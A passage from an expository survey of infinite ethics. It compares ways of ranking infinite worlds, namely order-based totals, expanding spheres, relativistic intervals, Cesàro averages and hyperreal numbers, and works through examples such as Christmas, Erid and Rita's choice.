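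Order does matter when welfare runs 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, … in one future and 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, … in the other. Jonsson argues that we may use running totals here, which favor the first future. A particular person might have been born at another time, but "whoever is born in period 7" could not have been born in period 8. This answers the structural objection, because Jonsson's locations have an order of their own, but the moral objection remains. The ranking now depends on when people are born, and Askell finds it quite implausible that birth order has moral significance.

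Jonsson's view handles his version of Cain's example well, because every life in it is worth living. But he admits that his view can conflict with Pareto over persons. He adapts a case from Askell in which infinitely many frozen embryos await incubation and conditions alternate between poor and good, giving successive people welfare of 1, 2, 1, 2, and so on. Incubating the embryos in a different order can move the first person from a poor period to a good one without making anyone else worse off. Pareto over persons counts this as an improvement, but Jonsson's view counts the two futures as equally good.

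Jonsson replies that it is peculiar for the order of incubation to matter when living conditions stay the same, especially to people who object to order-dependence. This reply seems weak, since on the person-based view the order matters only because it gives somebody a better life. He also leaves open how to match people when birth times differ slightly between futures.

### Comparing expected differences

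Arntzenius (2014), in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, proposes comparing acts by their expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. This can remove some dependence on order. For example, suppose an act makes today one unit better and each later day either one unit better or one unit worse, with equal and independent chances. The result will almost certainly include infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses. But the expected difference is +1 today and 0 on every later day, and these add up to 1 in any order.

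Expected differences don't help in Firing Line, where the outcomes are certain and the gains and losses are both still infinite. As Askell reports, Arntzenius's main principle adds up expected value over uniform expansions in space and time, so position still matters in such cases. Arntzenius acknowledges that this principle conflicts with Pareto over persons. He also offers a person-based alternative, the Weak People Criterion, which requires the same result under every numbering of the people. It avoids dependence on position, but Jonsson shows that it can't rank conservation above depletion.

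## Can physical space and time supply the structure the method needs?

Even if position can affect how good a world is, applying the expanding-spheres method requires knowing which position in one world corresponds to which in the other, where to start counting, and how far apart any two positions are. Physical spacetime provides less of this structure than you would expect from the early examples.

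### Matching positions

Wilkinson matches positions across outcomes through their shared past. No choice changes the past, so all the possible outcomes of a choice have the same history up to that moment. For example, Runnymede in 1215 is the same position in every outcome because King John agreed to Magna Carta there in each. We can then identify future positions by their distances from past ones. The point one second from now and a meter in front of where someone is now is the same position whatever that person does next.

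Worlds with no common history can't be matched in this way. Wilkinson accepts this because nobody ever has to choose between such worlds. That is reasonable if the method is only meant to guide action, but it gives up part of the original aim. For example, we can't use the method to judge whether a universe with a completely different history would have been better.

### Where to start

SBI3 needs no privileged centre, because every starting region has to give the same result. If the results differ, SBI3 does not rank the worlds. Suppose one world is a line of positions numbered by the integers, with value k at position k, and another has value 0 everywhere. The table shows the first world's running total as the region grows by one position on each side.

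| Starting position | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −7 |

The total is always positive from position 1 and always negative from position −1, so SBI3 gives no ranking. This can happen even with small values. If every positive position has value +1 and every negative one has value −1, the total settles at 2 from position 1 and at −2 from position −1.

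In the first example, leaving the two worlds unranked is the right result for anyone who thinks no position is special. Suppose the world with value k at position k is at least as good as the empty world. Its mirror image should then be at least as good as the empty world too. But the mirror image has value −k at position k, so adding the original values to both sides makes the empty world at least as good as the original, and the two must be equally good. Shifting the whole pattern one place in the negative direction should make no difference either, but it raises the value at every position by 1, which is an improvement by Pareto over positions. Supposing instead that the empty world is at least as good leads to the same contradiction, so the two worlds must be incomparable.

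Bostrom considers a version centred on the person making the decision. It adds up the value in a sphere around the agent, then in spheres of twice the volume, three times the volume, and so on. The sequence of totals defines a hyperreal number, a kind of number that can be infinitely large but still obeys the ordinary rules of arithmetic. This gives each world a value instead of only a place in a ranking. But in the example above, an agent at position 1 would calculate that the world is infinitely good, while an agent at position −1 would calculate that the same world is infinitely bad, and neither would have made a mistake.

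Even an agent's position does not always provide a centre. In a world that Bostrom labels w17, the agent lives in an endless row of locations worth 1 each. A second row lies beyond the whole of the first, with values … −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 …. No finite distance connects the agent to the second row, so nothing determines where to start counting there, and the table shows how much the result depends on that choice. Bostrom accepts that the value of this row is undefined. Separate universes with no common background space pose a further difficulty, because spheres in one would never reach the others. Wilkinson's approach doesn't cover this case either, because it requires a distance between every two points.

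### Distance and the shape of regions

Wilkinson's first principle for spacetime, SE1, is the expanding-circles test described earlier, in which the better world's running total must eventually become higher and stay higher from every starting point. SE1 also counts two worlds as equally good if, from every starting point, their running totals are the same at every radius beyond some limit.

Wilkinson measures distance as if with a ruler on a diagram of space and time, so that d² = Δx² + Δt², where Δx is the distance in space and Δt the distance in time. This requires an exchange rate between meters and seconds. He considers other exchange rates, and other exponents in place of 2, and says that they would give the same verdicts in his test cases. But Askell showed that the exchange rate affects the verdict in Cain's sphere of suffering. The exponent affects the verdict in one of Wilkinson's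 own cases, Christmas.

A family celebrates Christmas in the same house every year, forever. If one generation moved, every later celebration would take place at the new house and be just as enjoyable. Moving would change the value each year by −1 at the old house and +1 at the new one. If we start counting at the old house, each −1 comes slightly before its matching +1, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0. If we start at the new house, it alternates between +1 and 0. SE1 therefore does not rank moving against staying, even if the family moves by only a millimeter.

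In another case, the queen of a kingdom that will last forever can choose between two dates, half a year apart, for an annual public holiday. The later date makes the first holiday slightly better, worth 1.01 instead of 1, and changes nothing else. The running total for the later date minus that for the earlier one alternates between −0.99 and +0.01, so SE1 again does not rank the two dates.

Wilkinson's repair, SE2, accounts for how large each lead is and how long it lasts as the radius grows. It plots the two worlds' running totals against the radius and adds up the area between the curves, counting it as positive where the first world is ahead and negative where it is behind. The first world is better if this area grows to positive infinity from every starting point. The worlds are equally good if the area always stays within finite bounds.

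This works well for the public holiday. The earlier date is ahead by 0.99 for half of each year and behind by 0.01 for the other half, so it is better. A half-year delay effectively removes half a festival, which fits the fact that a full-year delay would remove the first one.

Wilkinson says that SE2 also makes the two worlds in Christmas equally good, because the periods when one world leads shrink fast enough to have a finite total length. But with his measure of distance, their total length is infinite. Suppose the new house is one unit away, on a scale where a year is also one unit. Starting from the old house, the nth celebration there is at distance n, and the one at the new house is at distance √(n² + 1). The gap is 0.41 in the first year, 0.24 in the second and 0.05 in the tenth, and it approaches 1/(2n). The gaps add up to about 2.5 over a hundred years and 4.8 over ten thousand,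 and the total grows without limit, as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The area therefore goes to negative infinity from the old house and to positive infinity from the new one, so SE2 doesn't rank the two worlds. If the new house were closer, the total would grow more slowly but still without limit.

With an exponent of 3 instead of 2, the gaps would shrink roughly as 1/n², their total would be finite, and SE2 would rank the worlds as equally good. The verdict therefore depends on whether the regions are round or slightly squarer. Askell considers fully square regions. Wilkinson admits that these may avoid the problem in Christmas, but he finds the choice somewhat arbitrary.

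### Random effects that never end

Most real choices have messier effects. In Wilkinson's example Writing or Netflix, Rita can either finish a paper that will lead a policymaker to fund aid that saves k lives, or watch television. As in Askell's example of the cure, her choice affects who lives throughout an infinite future. Wilkinson models the later differences as an endless series of independent random changes, each as likely to be good as bad.

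The difference between the running totals is then k plus a random walk. Such a walk keeps returning to zero however large k is, so with probability 1 SE1 does not rank the worlds. Wilkinson argues that SE2 solves the problem. The chance that the area lies between any two fixed bounds shrinks towards zero as the radius grows, and he concludes that the area must eventually go to positive or negative infinity, which would make one of the worlds strictly better.

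This doesn't follow, because the area could be enormous at every late stage and still keep changing sign. If the random changes are X₁, X₂, X₃, …, the area after n of them is nk + nX₁ + (n − 1)X₂ + … + Xₙ. Rita's benefit contributes nk. If the changes have finite variance, the random part has a typical size proportional to n^1.5, so it eventually becomes much larger than the benefit. The table gives approximate figures for k = 5 and random changes of +1 or −1.

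| Changes so far | Rita's contribution to the area | Typical size of the random part | Chance that the area is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 580 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 577,000 | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 million | 577 million | 50% |

Under the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law, an event that depends on a sequence of independent random changes with the same distribution has probability 0 or 1 if reordering finitely many of them can't affect whether it occurs. Here, such a reordering alters the area by a fixed amount from some point on, which can't affect whether the area goes to positive infinity. If the probability of that were 1, the chance of a positive area would approach 1, but it approaches one half. The probability is therefore 0, and the same argument applies to negative infinity. The area keeps swinging arbitrarily far in both directions, so SE2 appears to give no verdict,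 just as SE1 gave none.

This is a serious problem for Wilkinson, because he thinks choices with lasting random effects are common, and his main reason for counting position was to avoid widespread incomparability. Arntzenius's expected differences do rank Rita's options, since the differences are k at first and 0 at every later time. But they compare acts under uncertainty and don't determine which outcome is actually better.

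### Relativity

According to special relativity, there is no single correct distance in time between two events, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Two observers moving steadily relative to each other measure different durations and lengths, and they can disagree about which of two distant events happened first. No experiment can show that one of them is really at rest. If one observer draws a sphere in spacetime, the other will see it as stretched and tilted.

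Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* shows how this affects the ranking of worlds. In its example, people on the planet Erid will be born at regular intervals forever, all equally happy. If a traveler visits, the spacecraft will set Erid's star system in motion without making anyone better or worse off.

Suppose Erid has one birth a year and the visit sets it moving at four fifths of the speed of light, as in Wilkinson's diagram. For an observer at rest relative to the undisturbed planet, time on the moving planet runs slow, so its births are 1⅔ years apart and happen farther and farther away. A sphere around the visit with a radius of 100 years (and 100 light-years) contains 100 births on the undisturbed planet and 46 on the moving one. For an observer traveling with the moving planet, the numbers are reversed. SE1 would therefore rank the worlds in opposite orders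 for the two observers. The same disagreement arises at any speed above zero.

Wilkinson rejects the idea that the better outcome depends on how fast the person judging is moving. If we require observers at every speed to agree, we get no ranking even in simple cases like Erid. Arntzenius credits Cian Dorr with a proposal that uses the region light could cross between an earlier and a later point. All observers agree on that region once they have the two points, but the choice of points still favors a particular velocity.

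Another option is the spacetime interval, which all observers agree on. It is given by s² = Δx² − Δt², with time measured in units that make the speed of light 1. When one event can affect another, the interval gives the time that would pass on a clock traveling steadily between them. However, the points within a fixed interval of a starting point form a region that extends forever along light rays. This region can contain infinitely many people, which brings back the original problem.

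Wilkinson's replacement, RSE, keeps the interval but restricts what we have to count. An agent can affect only events that a signal from them could reach without exceeding the speed of light, so the available outcomes are identical everywhere else. If we start from a point in the agent's past, only a finite volume of each region lies in the part of spacetime the agent can affect, so the difference in value is finite. RSE also doesn't require all starting points to agree. One world is better if some starting point gives it a permanent finite lead and no starting point gives the other world such a lead. The worlds are equally good if some starting point gives a permanent tie and none gives either world a permanent lead.

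Wilkinson acknowledges that this can produce intransitive rankings, and he suggests fixing them by comparing areas, as in SE2. He also says that RSE makes the two outcomes for Erid equally good. This seems true if the starting point is the visit, because the nth birth on either planet is n years away by that planet's own clock, but other starting points give different results. The table shows the intervals, in years, from a point on the undisturbed planet's path three years before the visit.

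| Birth | Undisturbed planet | Moving planet |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 4.5 |
| 10th | 13 | 14.5 |
| 100th | 103 | 104.9 |

In general, the intervals are n + 3 and √(n² + 10n + 9), and the gap between them approaches two years. The undisturbed planet is ahead from the fourth birth on. If we start three years before the visit on the moving planet's path, extended backwards in a straight line, the moving planet is always ahead. RSE therefore implies nothing about Erid. Comparing areas doesn't help, because they go to infinity in opposite directions. At lower speeds, an earlier starting point has the same effect in flat spacetime.

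The underlying difficulty is that choosing a starting point in the agent's past also picks out a velocity, that of someone traveling steadily from that point to the agent. RSE's measure of distance does not depend on the observer's velocity, but the choice of starting point reintroduces a velocity.

In general relativity, matter curves spacetime, so an act that moves matter changes the distances between later points. A point in one outcome may then correspond to several points in the other, or to none. Wilkinson counts a missing point as having value 0 and adds up the values of multiple counterparts, which is enough if we only need the total for a whole region. He replaces the flat interval with the equivalent for curved spacetime and speculates that RSE will work in most realistic cases, though probably not in spacetimes where a path can loop back into its own past.

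### Averages and infinite numbers

In *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, Pivato (2023) argues for comparing averages instead of totals. We take the average welfare of everyone within a given distance of a centre and see what it approaches as the distance grows. This requires no matching across worlds. Pivato doubts that it makes sense to call someone in one world the same person as someone in a very different one.

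The choice of centre also stops mattering if the population grows subexponentially, meaning that a band of any fixed width adds a share of people that shrinks toward zero as the region expands. Pivato's companion paper, *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime* (2023), proves this. If two centres are a distance R apart, the region of radius r around one lies between the regions of radius r − R and r + R around the other. Those two regions contain nearly the same people when r is large, so if welfare is bounded, the averages approach the same value.

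Pivato treats velocity in a similar way. A region of size r includes everyone whose life falls within distance r according to at least one observer whose velocity is close enough to a chosen velocity. The range of velocities that count as close enough widens as r grows. The original choice of velocity therefore does not affect the result, for the same reason that the choice of centre does not.

This handles relativity better than RSE, but it has serious drawbacks. Like density, the average doesn't change when only finitely many people benefit, as with Rita's k lives. The random changes average out to zero, so her two options are equally good by this measure whether she saves one person or a million. Some averages also never converge. Pivato gives a sequence that begins 0, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, then has four 1s and four −1s, then eight of each, and so on. Its average keeps swinging between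 0 and just over 1/3. And if welfare is unbounded, the average can still depend on the centre. In the world with value k at position k, the average is 1 when centred on position 1 and −1 when centred on position −1.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) develops the hyperreal approach, which Ord had suggested to Bostrom in 2004. Ord expands a cube or sphere from an origin and records the total welfare inside it at each stage. If welfare has the same density ρ everywhere, a cube gives a total of 8ρω³, where ω is the infinite number defined by the sequence 1, 2, 3, …. Adding five units of welfare anywhere raises the total by exactly five, so this approach can detect small benefits that disappear in averages.

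However, it doesn't settle cases where the running totals keep crossing. To decide which of two such sequences is larger, we need a rule called an ultrafilter, which specifies which infinite sets of stages are decisive. There are many possible ultrafilters, and they can give different answers. In Bostrom's example, the running totals are 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, …, and the world is better than, worse than, or as good as an empty one, depending on the ultrafilter. Ord counts one option as better only if it is better under every ultrafilter, and he notes that this gives the same ranking as comparing running totals directly. Rita's outcomes would therefore remain unranked.

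Ord also acknowledges that his method needs a privileged origin, which physical space is widely thought to lack. He calls this one of many problems that relativity raises for evaluating infinite spaces, and he thinks the theory needs much more development before it could work in a physically realistic universe.
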